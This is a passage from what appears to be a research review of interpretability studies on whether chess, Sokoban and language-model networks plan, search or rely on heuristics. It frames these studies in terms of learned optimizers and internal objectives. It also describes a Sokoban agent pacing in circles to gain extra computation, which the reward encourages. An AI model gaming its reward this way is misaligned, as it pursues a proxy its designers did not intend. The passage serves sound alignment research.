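Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the network's activations. It was right 92% of the time, against 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence that the network calculates a later move and uses it to choose the present one, but it covers only a small, unusual set of positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker where the two squares differed. Because puzzles were included only if the large network solved them, the method also can't find look-ahead along a line that turns out to be bad.

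Changing the activations on the square where the opponent's reply lands had no comparable effect, even though a player who looks ahead has to consider that reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

### Weighing one line against another

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares lines. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network would play about half the time. Each first move has its own follow-up. Disrupting the square of one move's follow-up often made the network more likely to choose the other first move. A network that stored only one continuation would not show this pattern, so the result supports the comparison condition.

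Cruz also found effects from the fifth and seventh moves. The probe's accuracy fell with distance and was low by the seventh, as expected of a network with only 15 layers to work through the moves. The layer-12 head that carries information back from the third move also does so from later moves if the squares form a similar pattern. The network could be using a general method for calculating ahead or a rule that responds to a familiar arrangement of squares, and Cruz says the experiments can't distinguish between the two. Researchers have a similar disagreement about networks trained on the board game Othello.

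In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined several candidate moves in a newer Leela network. They replaced the network's layers with approximations built from features, each of which responds to something a player can recognise, such as the squares a bishop can reach. They then switched features off one at a time to trace which ones raised or lowered the probability of each candidate move. The traces for different candidates ran largely in parallel.

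In one position, White can checkmate in one move by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for another queen move. The trace for the mate included the bishop that protects the queen and the enemy rook that guards the square. Lin and colleagues attribute the mate's low probability to defence features, linked to a pawn on g2, that had too much influence.

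Parallel traces are weaker evidence of search than they may seem, because the policy head computes a separate score for every move. Even a network that scored moves without looking ahead would therefore show some parallel structure. The finding that a move's score depends on what follows it is stronger evidence that the network compares moves.

### Solutions that the network drops

Sandmann and colleagues computed move probabilities after each layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied, by removing what the later layers add and passing the result to the policy head. They rated the resulting players on the Elo scale, on which a 100-point lead means scoring about 64% against the weaker player. The rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 1,117 after the twelfth and 2,268 for the whole network. In many puzzles, as with the missed checkmate, a middle layer ranked the winning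 move first but the whole network played something else. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles.

Using almost the same filters as the earlier study, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice and 45.6% ended in checkmate. In 68.3%, the network chose a quiet move instead of the correct one. When the experimenters played both moves and evaluated the resulting positions with the value head, it gave the correct move the higher chance of winning in 97.0% of cases, so a program that looked one move ahead and used the value head to choose between the two would nearly always have chosen correctly.

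The network still looked ahead in these positions. The third move's landing square had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Most forgotten puzzles (63.4%) were still solved just before the last layer's final step.

Some of the middle layers' successes may involve little calculation. These layers are biased toward checks and captures, and the solutions to forgotten puzzles are mostly checks and captures, so a bias toward aggressive moves would find many of them. The experimenters tested this on puzzles where the right move still ranked first after the second-to-last layer and patching had found look-ahead. Cutting the one attention weight that carries information back from the third move removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, the move could have come from other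 heads or from the general bias toward aggressive moves.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safety. To test this, they used an older chess engine's formulas for things such as king safety and threats to score the moves favoured by each layer. Middle layers favoured attacking moves, while late layers favoured moves that protect the player's own king. They then shifted the activations in one late layer so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the changed network newly solved 519 and no longer solved 129.

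The steering experiment shows that a preference for safe moves causes many of the failures. It is weaker evidence that each recovered solution was already present in the network, because the same shift also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward risky moves, so steering a network toward them helps with puzzles in general.

When the experimenters ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move, so the failures don't come from the training signal. The loss would have pushed the network towards the solution if these positions had come up in training, but they probably never did. The most likely explanation is that cautious play lowers the loss on ordinary positions, and the network also plays cautiously in rare positions where that is wrong.

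Sandmann and colleagues conclude that finding an algorithm inside a network is not enough to tell how the network will behave, and their evidence supports this for one chess network. Someone who found a search process inside a language model could not assume that its results affect the output. But someone who looked only at the Leela network's moves would have concluded that it misses these sacrifices, even though a small change to one layer made it play most of them.

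### Rewarding results after imitation

If imitation leaves good moves ranked just below the top choice, training on the results of games might raise their rank. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) tried this on one of Leela's newer networks. The network played against itself without search, and training made it more likely to choose moves that improved its estimated chance of winning. In the paper's preferred version, a penalty also kept it from abandoning moves that the original network had rated as promising.

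After 2,000 training steps, accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. The network found 81% of checkmates in four, up from 77%. The best version gained about 17 Elo points, with an uncertainty of about 8, and scored 52% over 1,000 games against the original.

Nearly all the gains came at positions where the original network had almost chosen the right move. The original network chose a wrong move at 6,840 positions in the puzzles, and in 71% of these the right move was its second choice. The two versions that used the original network as a guide corrected about 41% of the mistakes where the right move had started with a probability above 0.3. Where it had started below 0.05, they corrected none of 390. Reinforcement learning of this kind strengthens only moves that the network tries, so a move that it almost never plays has almost no chance of being strengthened. A much longer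 run might correct more of these mistakes, but this one mostly reordered moves that were already fairly likely after imitation training.

Miłosz and colleagues also trained a copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions. It scored 96.8% on puzzles, the highest of any version, but was about 258 Elo points weaker than the original in full games, taking roughly one point in five against it. Puzzle success, which most of the evidence in this section relies on, is therefore a poor guide to how well a chess network plays in general.

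### A network that learned to plan from reward

Sokoban networks make a useful contrast because they learn from reward instead of imitating recorded games. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The most closely studied networks have no built-in simulator of the game. They keep an internal state from one move to the next and update it three times before each move.

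Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Together, the probes' outputs looked like a plan, with arrows joining boxes to targets. The plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes the network replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five moves of a level, the plans improved with each internal update.

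They then edited the plans. In levels built with a short route and a long one, they added the probe's direction vectors to the network's state to mark the short route as unused and point the player towards the long one. The player took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which of three layers they edited. With vectors from untrained probes, it did so in about 30%. Redirecting a box was harder and succeeded in 56% to 81% of attempts.

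In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a separate group, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), found that such a plan can predict moves about 50 steps ahead. They also describe the player walking in circles at the start of a level. Each extra step gives the network more internal updates before it has to commit to a push, and they show that the reward encourages this.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism:

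- **Storing routes:** particular parts of the internal state each stand for one direction, and a high value on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in that direction.
- **Extending them:** the weights lengthen a route by a square or so at each update, working from both ends.
- **Cutting them back:** walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
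- **Choosing:** when two routes compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

They confirmed the last step by removing the connections between two directions, after which both routes stayed active and the network no longer settled on one. They also found the same main parts in four other networks they had trained separately. Scaling up the route-extending weights by 1.4 let a network trained on 10-by-10 levels solve a 40-by-40 level.

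### What the moves are scored for

The Sokoban evidence meets the comparison condition better than the chess evidence does, because the researchers have identified the competing routes and the connections that select between them. The Sokoban network also comes closer to having a learned objective. Taufeeque and colleagues say it settles the question of whether learned optimizers that act as agents exist. They liken the strength of a route to an internal estimate of its value, which targets raise and obstacles lower.

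That estimate differs slightly from the reward. In training, each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so shorter solutions score higher, but the network's route strengths don't encode length. The network usually picks short routes because they connect box and target first, and the experimenters used this to make the player take the longer of two routes. Hubinger and colleagues expected a network with limited computing time to use this kind of easily computed substitute.

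It is less clear what the Leela network uses to score moves. It calculates consequences, such as whether a rook on h4 gives checkmate, and these calculations raise or lower a move's probability. But nobody has found a single internal quantity that ranks the candidates. The forgotten puzzles are evidence that the policy head doesn't simply pick the move the value head would rate highest. The policy head seems to combine look-ahead with learned patterns about which moves are usually sound. This fits the training objective, which was to match visit counts rather than to win games.

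The Sokoban network was rewarded for solving levels, so planning directly increased its reward, whereas the Leela network was never rewarded for winning and learned to look ahead by imitating labels produced by a program that looks ahead. Ordinary text also contains the results of planning, but it seldom gives a consistent score for every option in every situation. The Leela result is therefore good evidence that imitation can produce look-ahead, but only a rough guide to how much look-ahead pretraining on text produces.

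None of these studies found a network that chose moves for their effects outside the game, which is unsurprising given the networks' inputs. The Leela network receives the current and recent positions and a few facts about the rules, such as castling rights, but nothing about the opponent's mood, the clock or the computer. The Sokoban network's input is a grid. Within that grid it arguably meets all three conditions for ranking outcomes, but it has no way to represent anything outside it. The lack of such findings is therefore weak evidence about language models, whose input describes people, companies and other language models.

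Walking in circles is the closest example here of a network acting on something other than the puzzle, because the steps change how much computing the network does without moving the boxes. A Leela network couldn't gain computation by making extra moves, because it runs one forward pass per position regardless of what came before.

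## Inspecting language models for planned words

The researchers who studied chess and Sokoban networks could work out which later moves mattered and then look for them inside the network. This is seldom possible with ordinary text, because a sentence can continue in many ways. Rhyming verse is an exception because the end of one line limits the words that can end the next. A writer who ignores the rhyme until the last moment may find that no rhyming word fits the sentence.

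### A rabbit before the line begins

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, with the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues built an approximate version of the network out of 30 million features, much as Lin and colleagues did for a chess network, and traced which features had made "rabbit" likely. Some of the important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features then raised the probability of that word at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model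 to write a sensible line word by word, choosing a rhyme only at the end.

The approximate version can mislead, so they also changed activations in the real model. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model end the line with "habit" much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". In another test, they suppressed the features for both words and strengthened a feature for "green" that they had found in a different poem. These changes affected the last word only when made at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the injected word. For instance, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

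The planned word also affected the words before it. In the carrot couplet, the "rabbit" features activated features that usually appear before comparisons. These made "like" more probable, and "like" leads easily to an animal. When the "rabbit" features were suppressed, the model switched to a phrase that suited "habit".

This meets part of the comparison condition for ranking outcomes, because the network represented two possible endings at once and used one when the experimenters removed the other. How the network chooses between them is less clear. It may simply use the more strongly activated word, much as the Sokoban networks followed the stronger route.

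Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their features missed the words. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Anthropic had also trained the model extensively after the prediction stage, so we can't tell from the couplet how much planning comes from prediction alone.

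### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines latent planning based on this kind of result. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or idea that causes the model both to output that word at some point beyond the next token (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

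They define planning in causal terms because a network's activations can contain information about later words without any planning. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably read many later tokens from its activations, although counting by twos requires no plan. A model completing a sentence that starts "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the next word is "is" whatever the capital, so the representation of Austin probably doesn't affect the words leading up to "Austin".

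Earlier work mostly looked for information about later tokens. In 2023, Pal and colleagues found that a single hidden state in GPT-J, an open language model, can contain information about several later tokens. In 2024, Wu, Morris and Levine asked whether language models plan ahead for future tokens. Training can reward such planning because the loss on later tokens also adjusts earlier hidden states. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025), Wu and colleagues found little sign of planning in small models and a modest ability to predict later tokens in larger ones. Finding such information with a probe doesn't show whether the model uses it to choose the words in between.

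An experiment by Hanna and Ameisen shows how large the gap can be. They gave models the opening sentence of a simple story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. Their probes read the activations on the last token of the prompt and predicted fairly well which of four common animals the model would choose. Scores for the best models were between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect. Zhichen Dong and colleagues had treated successful probing of this kind as evidence of planning.

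They then replaced all the activations on that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the other prompt's animal, and most kept the original one. The model may have stored the choice in several places, in which case changing one token would have little effect. But the sentences also contained little that prepared for a particular animal. One described "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

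### An article that depends on the noun

In English, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, which makes it a small test of backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen had models complete 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 105 of which called for "an". For example, the natural continuation of "Someone who handles financial records is" is "an accountant". To choose "an" because of the noun that follows, a model has to represent that noun one token early.

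They studied the internal workings of five of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. All five chose "a" more than 80% of the time when it was the right article, but only the 14-billion-weight model chose "an" that often when "an" was right. The two smallest always chose "a", which requires no planning and is right for 77% of the descriptions.

In the model with 14 billion weights, features for accounting and accountants were active on the word "is", which activated features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set such planning features to zero in cases the models had got right, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five in cases the models had got wrong, the probability rose sharply, even in models with 4 and 8 billion weights. The same changes had almost no effect when the right article was "a", probably because the models choose "a" by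 default. Strengthening randomly chosen features did not help.

Much of the "accountant" feature's effect on the probability of "an" must pass through the features for writing an article, because most of the effect disappeared when Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all the others fixed. To test whether the model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word, they used a task in which animals leave and the model must write "there is 1 dog" or "there are 3 dogs". It's much harder to see "is 1 dog" as a single word, and the larger models still chose the right verb. The smallest models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they had worked out the number but hadn't used it to choose the verb.

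Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, ran a similar test on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They took a set of questions that led to one answer, such as "whale", and a set that led to another, such as "elephant". For each set, they averaged the model's activations at a chosen token near the end of the question. The difference between the averages gives a steering vector, which they added to the activations at that token when the model answered a new question:

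$$s = 1.5\,\bigl(\bar{x}_{\text{elephant}} - \bar{x}_{\text{whale}}\bigr)$$

Steering towards "elephant" made the models answer "elephant" more often. In all 23 models, it also made "an" more common and "a" less common.

In a follow-up with Google's Gemma 3 27B, Maar and colleagues asked how many keys were left after someone lost 4 of 7. Steering towards an answer of 1 made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they typed "is" themselves, without steering, the model never continued with "1". The steering had therefore changed the planned number as well as the verb. The effect was unusually strong on this prompt. Across all the prompts, the number changed at most 9% of the time.

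### How far ahead open models plan a rhyme

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires planning only one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether open models plan a whole line, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to, by giving the Qwen models 985 first lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. It began most second lines with little sign of a plan. Near the end of the line, features that signal a line ending caused it to retrieve, from the end of the first line, the sound it had to match.

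Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words in the middle of the line also changed, and might have been preparing for the new rhyme. To test this, they removed the last word from both the new line and the original line, and let the model finish each one while they kept steering it. The model produced the new rhyme equally often from either line, which suggests that the new words had not made it easier to reach.

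Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They took couplets that a model had written, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the ending. One line was "And stood for years, enduring every", which the model had originally ended with "trick" to rhyme with "brick". If the model had planned the rhyme while writing the line, the remaining words should favour an ending with the same sound, even without a first line to rhyme with. All 23 models restored the original sound more often than chance would predict. Steering a model towards a different rhyme also changed the words leading up to it. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Google's Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards the sound in "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in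 a golden light".

The difference between the tests probably explains much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model when it chose the last word, so the injected rhyme could appear regardless of the words before it. In the test by Maar and colleagues, only the words of the second line can push the model towards the rhyme. But because the test removes just one word, a model could pass it by preparing a short phrase such as "a golden light".

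Other evidence also suggests that open models plan phrases rather than whole lines. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry rhyme information from the first line. In four couplets, replacing only these heads' outputs reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they affect word choice mainly near the end of the second. Hanna and Ameisen found features in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that promoted "night" shortly before the model wrote "in the night". Such features appeared in a small minority of couplets. When they strengthened similar features in ordinary stories, only about 10% of the model's outputs contained the promoted word, made sense, and had changed to suit that word.

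Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the carrot couplet, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" as the second line. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write that word, so this small model had improvised the rhyme rather than planned it.

Open models also seem to plan a rhyme sound more readily than a specific word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models towards ending a line with "night" or "light". This changed the chance of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Steering towards a rhyme sound could have a larger effect.

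### What happens at the line break

Most of these rhyming experiments steered the model at the last word of the first line, which makes the results ambiguous. A model that picks its rhyme only at the end of the second line also uses the activations at that word, so changing them would change its rhyme too. A successful change therefore shows only that the model uses the first line's sound. The line break is a better place to look for planning, because information about the rhyme can be there only if the model moved it there before writing the second line.

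Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes at both places to predict the second line's rhyming word in 14 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first word of the second line. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. By this measure, every large model appeared to store a plan at the line break.

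Ma and Rui then used activation patching. They gave a model a line ending in one word, such as "fright", and replaced its activations at one token with those from a line ending in another word, such as "fear". They counted how often the model's next line then rhymed with the other word. The table gives the results of replacing the activations in every layer at once.

| Model | Patched at the first line's last word | Patched at the line break |
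|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the information at the line break. Patching just one layer there redirected 63% of its outputs. In its early layers, the last word of the first line controlled the rhyme. At around layer 30, the line break took over this role, and Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads. The other models, including one more than twice as large, continued to rely on the last word.

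Ma and Rui suggest that probes may succeed at the line break only because the model attends to the rhyming word from there, which leaves information at the line break that the model doesn't use later. This would explain why the information is present in every large model but only one uses it. Their patching results come from only five pairs of lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the rest is very wide.

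Maar and colleagues found a similar pattern with steering, which had a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. When they prevented Gemma 3 27B from attending to the line break, it still rhymed well by attending to the last word. It could also rhyme using only the line break, but it did best with both. So even in this model, the plan at the line break only supplements the older method of attending to the last word.

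Moving a rhyme sound to the line break also does not show latent planning by itself. Ma and Rui measured whether the last word changed, which tests forward planning, but not whether the model chose the preceding words to lead up to the new one.

### Ordinary text, code and paths

Verse forces a writer to think ahead, so results from verse might overstate how much models plan in general. Ma and Rui tested this by training probes on continuations of ordinary text. The probes became less accurate the further ahead they had to predict, and at eight tokens they were no better than a guess based on how common each word is, in any layer of the three models tested. The rhyming word in a couplet comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, and the probes did far better there. So models don't seem to routinely store particular words that far ahead. A probe for exact words could miss a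 looser plan, though, such as a plan to disagree with the previous paragraph.

Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in Gemma 2 2B as it wrote code, which requires more planning than most prose. By their test, which is much like Hanna and Ameisen's definition, a feature counts as planning if it promotes a later token and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes something in between, and removes the later token. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which has index 1 in Python. When the model was about to write a comma in the sorting command, features for "1" were already active. Suppressing them made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests.

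Nainani and colleagues analysed 60 programming tasks that the model could solve. Their method gave a clear result for 24, with the model planning in 13 and improvising in 11. In many of the unclear cases, the later token was already in the prompt, or suppressing the features turned the output into nonsense. Some of the 13 planning cases are also doubtful. In one, the model needed a formula containing "2", and the earliest feature that counted as planning was in the first layer, on the word "find" in the task description. A first-layer feature on that word can hardly represent a step in a formula. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some of their features respond to several unrelated things, which could produce false positives.

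Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, studied small networks that they had trained themselves. They compressed the network's activations on the prompt into one of a limited set of codes, *A*, and its activations at a later token into another, *B*. They then measured the mutual information between the codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

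$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If each code has two equally likely values that always match, this is one bit. If the codes are unrelated, it is zero.

On text from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its starting value after ten tokens. It stayed high when the task was to find a path between two points in a graph. For short paths, the activations on the prompt contained more information about the second point along the path than about the first. The networks may therefore have worked backwards from the goal. This method also solves star graphs, on which small networks trained from scratch managed only three steps.

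Each puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy. When a network trained on next-token prediction gave one correct path, its activations on the prompt shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct path as with the decoy. For longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45. The network held information about an option it didn't take, as a network that compares options must. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured statistical association and did not change any activations. The network might have found both paths and compared them, or it might have marked promising points and never used the marks for the unchosen path. Similar evidence overstated what a model was doing in both the animal stories and the line-break probes.

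### Models trained only on prediction

Most of the models above went through instruction tuning or other training after the prediction stage. Three of the studies included base models, which were trained only on prediction and so give better evidence about what prediction produces.

On the article test, the base versions of the Qwen models did slightly better than the tuned ones, choosing "an" correctly more often from 1.7 billion weights upwards. On the test with "is" and "are", the tuned models did much better. The base models got the number right but never became reliable at choosing "is". Hanna and Ameisen think the difference comes from the training data, because the article test resembles ordinary text and the other test involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises. They did not trace how the base models arrived at their answers.

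Maar and colleagues changed activations inside base models, which made up 11 of the 23 models they studied. This steering changed both the noun and the article before it in all of them. Steering at the line break also affected the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Tuned models rhymed more reliably and generally scored higher on the planning measures, but training on prediction alone was enough to produce the basic effect.

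Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma 2 2B solved all 11 of the programming tasks on which the instruction-tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model planned. Some drop was likely because they had chosen tasks that the tuned model could solve. In one task that the base model failed, some of its features promoted the correct "2" and others promoted a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. The base model already represented competing continuations, and Nainani and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning improves the choice between them.

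Prediction training may still give only a weak push towards planning. Hanna and Ameisen point to teacher forcing, in which the model always continues from the correct text, whatever it predicted. If a model gives "an" a probability of 0.1, its loss on that token is 2.3, but it then receives the correct "an" and can predict "accountant" as easily as if it had planned. They expect more pressure to plan in reinforcement learning, where a model has to continue from its own bad choices. They also suggest that a model learns to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with whichever lowers its loss most. This would explain why the Qwen models plan much better when choosing between "a" and "an" than when writing couplets. Much larger models may plan more, since planning increased with size in nearly all of the tests.

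### Planning words and planning outcomes

In all of these experiments, the network plans a rhyme, a noun, a number or a piece of code in its own text. The features involved are mostly the ordinary ones for those words. For example, the "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues injected also responds when the model reads about something green. Nothing in the results suggests that the model chose "rabbit" because of what a reader would do in response. The experiments therefore provide evidence mainly about the comparison condition, less about the learned objective, and very little about effects in the world.

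Evidence about effects in the world would require a similar experiment with an outcome in place of a word. Suppose a model drafts a letter to a tenant who is late with the rent. A model that planned a phrase might already represent "legal action" while writing the opening sentence, whereas a model that planned an outcome would represent the tenant paying, or moving out, as a result of the letter. To show that this representation affects what the model writes, researchers would have to change it and see whether the letter changes. For example, they could make the network predict that a firm letter will make this tenant leave, then check whether the letter becomes gentler.

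That result alone would not be enough, because a network predicting a landlord's letter would also have to represent what the landlord hopes to achieve. As with the cautious surgeon and the reckless gambler, researchers could change the landlord in the prompt from one who wants the rent to one who wants the flat back, and see whether the letter's intended outcome changes too. They could also tell the model that nobody will send the letter. A network that is only continuing a landlord's letter should write much the same text, while one that chooses text for its own effect on the tenant would be less likely to.

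Hanna and Ameisen describe how researchers could start by tracing back from a direction in the network's activations that stands for a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a certain suggestion, instead of from a single word. They say that few researchers have done this, and that the Qwen models they studied struggle with tasks complex enough to need it. Feature-based tracing is also hard to apply to larger open models, because few have the necessary sets of features.

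## Studies that find heuristics where search or a world model was expected

When researchers examined how networks do arithmetic, follow a board game or predict orbits, they often found many narrow rules instead of one general procedure. These studies are the best evidence that a network can predict well without a way to compare options or a model of the world to forecast with, both of which it would need to rank outcomes. Other studies have found that some language models plan words in advance and that chess and Sokoban networks look ahead.

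### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studies how four open language models answer questions such as "226 − 68 =". The models had 6 to 70 billion weights and no special training in arithmetic. Each number was a single token, so a model had to produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

Activation patching identified the parts of each network that matter for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, these parts accounted for 96% of the network's performance. Most of the calculation happened in individual neurons, and about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each layer of the second half of the network were enough to do the arithmetic.

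Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active in subtraction when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number in the question is even, or when the answer leaves a particular remainder when divided by a certain number. An automated check matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern.

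No single rule gives the answer, but a few together can. Suppose one rule slightly raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another does the same for answers ending in 8, and a third for answers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Only 158 fits all three rules, so it ends up with the highest score.

To test whether the rules cause the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that implement one type of rule. Accuracy on the questions that rule covered fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. In one of the models, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match a particular question, brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. The rules accumulated gradually during training, and they found no sign of a different method before them.

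The model adds up votes for an answer without comparing options by their outcomes, so this is a clear case of heuristics. Addition doesn't need search, but the result still bears on the argument that training favours search because search is a compact way to produce many answers. By the same reasoning, training should favour a compact method for addition, but here it produced heuristics.

### Whether the rules form a procedure

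Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models do have a compact method for addition. They studied three models, including two that Nikankin and colleagues had studied, and found that the models represent a number as a position on a line and on several circles, which work like dials with 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions. The models add by turning these dials. For 37 + 85, the ten-position dial moves from 7 to 2 and the hundred-position dial from 37 to 22. The line gives an approximate sum of 120, so the answer is 122.

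The study tested this by replacing activations in GPT-J with values from the fitted curves. When the inputs of the most important neurons were replaced, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values. The study could not isolate the step that turns the dials, and it acknowledges that the models may also use other methods.

The two accounts overlap, because a neuron that responds to answers ending in 2 both follows a narrow rule and responds to one position on the ten-position dial. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into groups, each of which computes the sum for one dial. The model uses the same neurons for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied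 the relevant activations from a month question into a plain sum, the model tended to output the intermediate sum from the month question. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, the copied activations gave the right sum 63% of the time.

The rules also work when the same problem is written in different forms. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same problems as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. When Llama-3-8B solved a problem in one form but failed it in another, copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

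A collection of rules can therefore be a reusable component, which makes it harder to distinguish heuristics from an algorithm. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) explains how models compare measurements as a weighted combination of simple cues, but notes that such an explanation does not uniquely identify the mechanism.

### How a network keeps track of an Othello board

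In the board game Othello, a player traps a line of the opponent's pieces between two of their own, and the trapped pieces change colour. A move is legal only if it traps at least one piece. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million weights, to predict the next move in games made up of random legal moves. It receives the list of moves but not the board, yet more than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal. Because the moves in its data were random, the network had no planning to imitate, so the experiment tests only whether prediction produces a model of the situation.

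Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* how researchers found a representation of the board inside the network. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Simple probes, which only take weighted sums of activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time, while more complex ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues instead used simple probes to read whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes read the board with more than 99% accuracy from the end of the fourth layer. Editing the activations to change the board also changed the predicted moves to match, so the network uses this representation to predict moves.

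The 2024 interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* found that the network computes the state of the board using many rules that each cover a small area. One rule is that if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. The network also picks legal moves by recognising local patterns. Othello has 1,036 arrangements of pieces that can make a move legal, and neurons in three of the network's eight layers detect about 75% of them almost without error. The researchers' best guess was that the network has only a collection of independent rules, though they could not rule out that it also has a single short algorithm.

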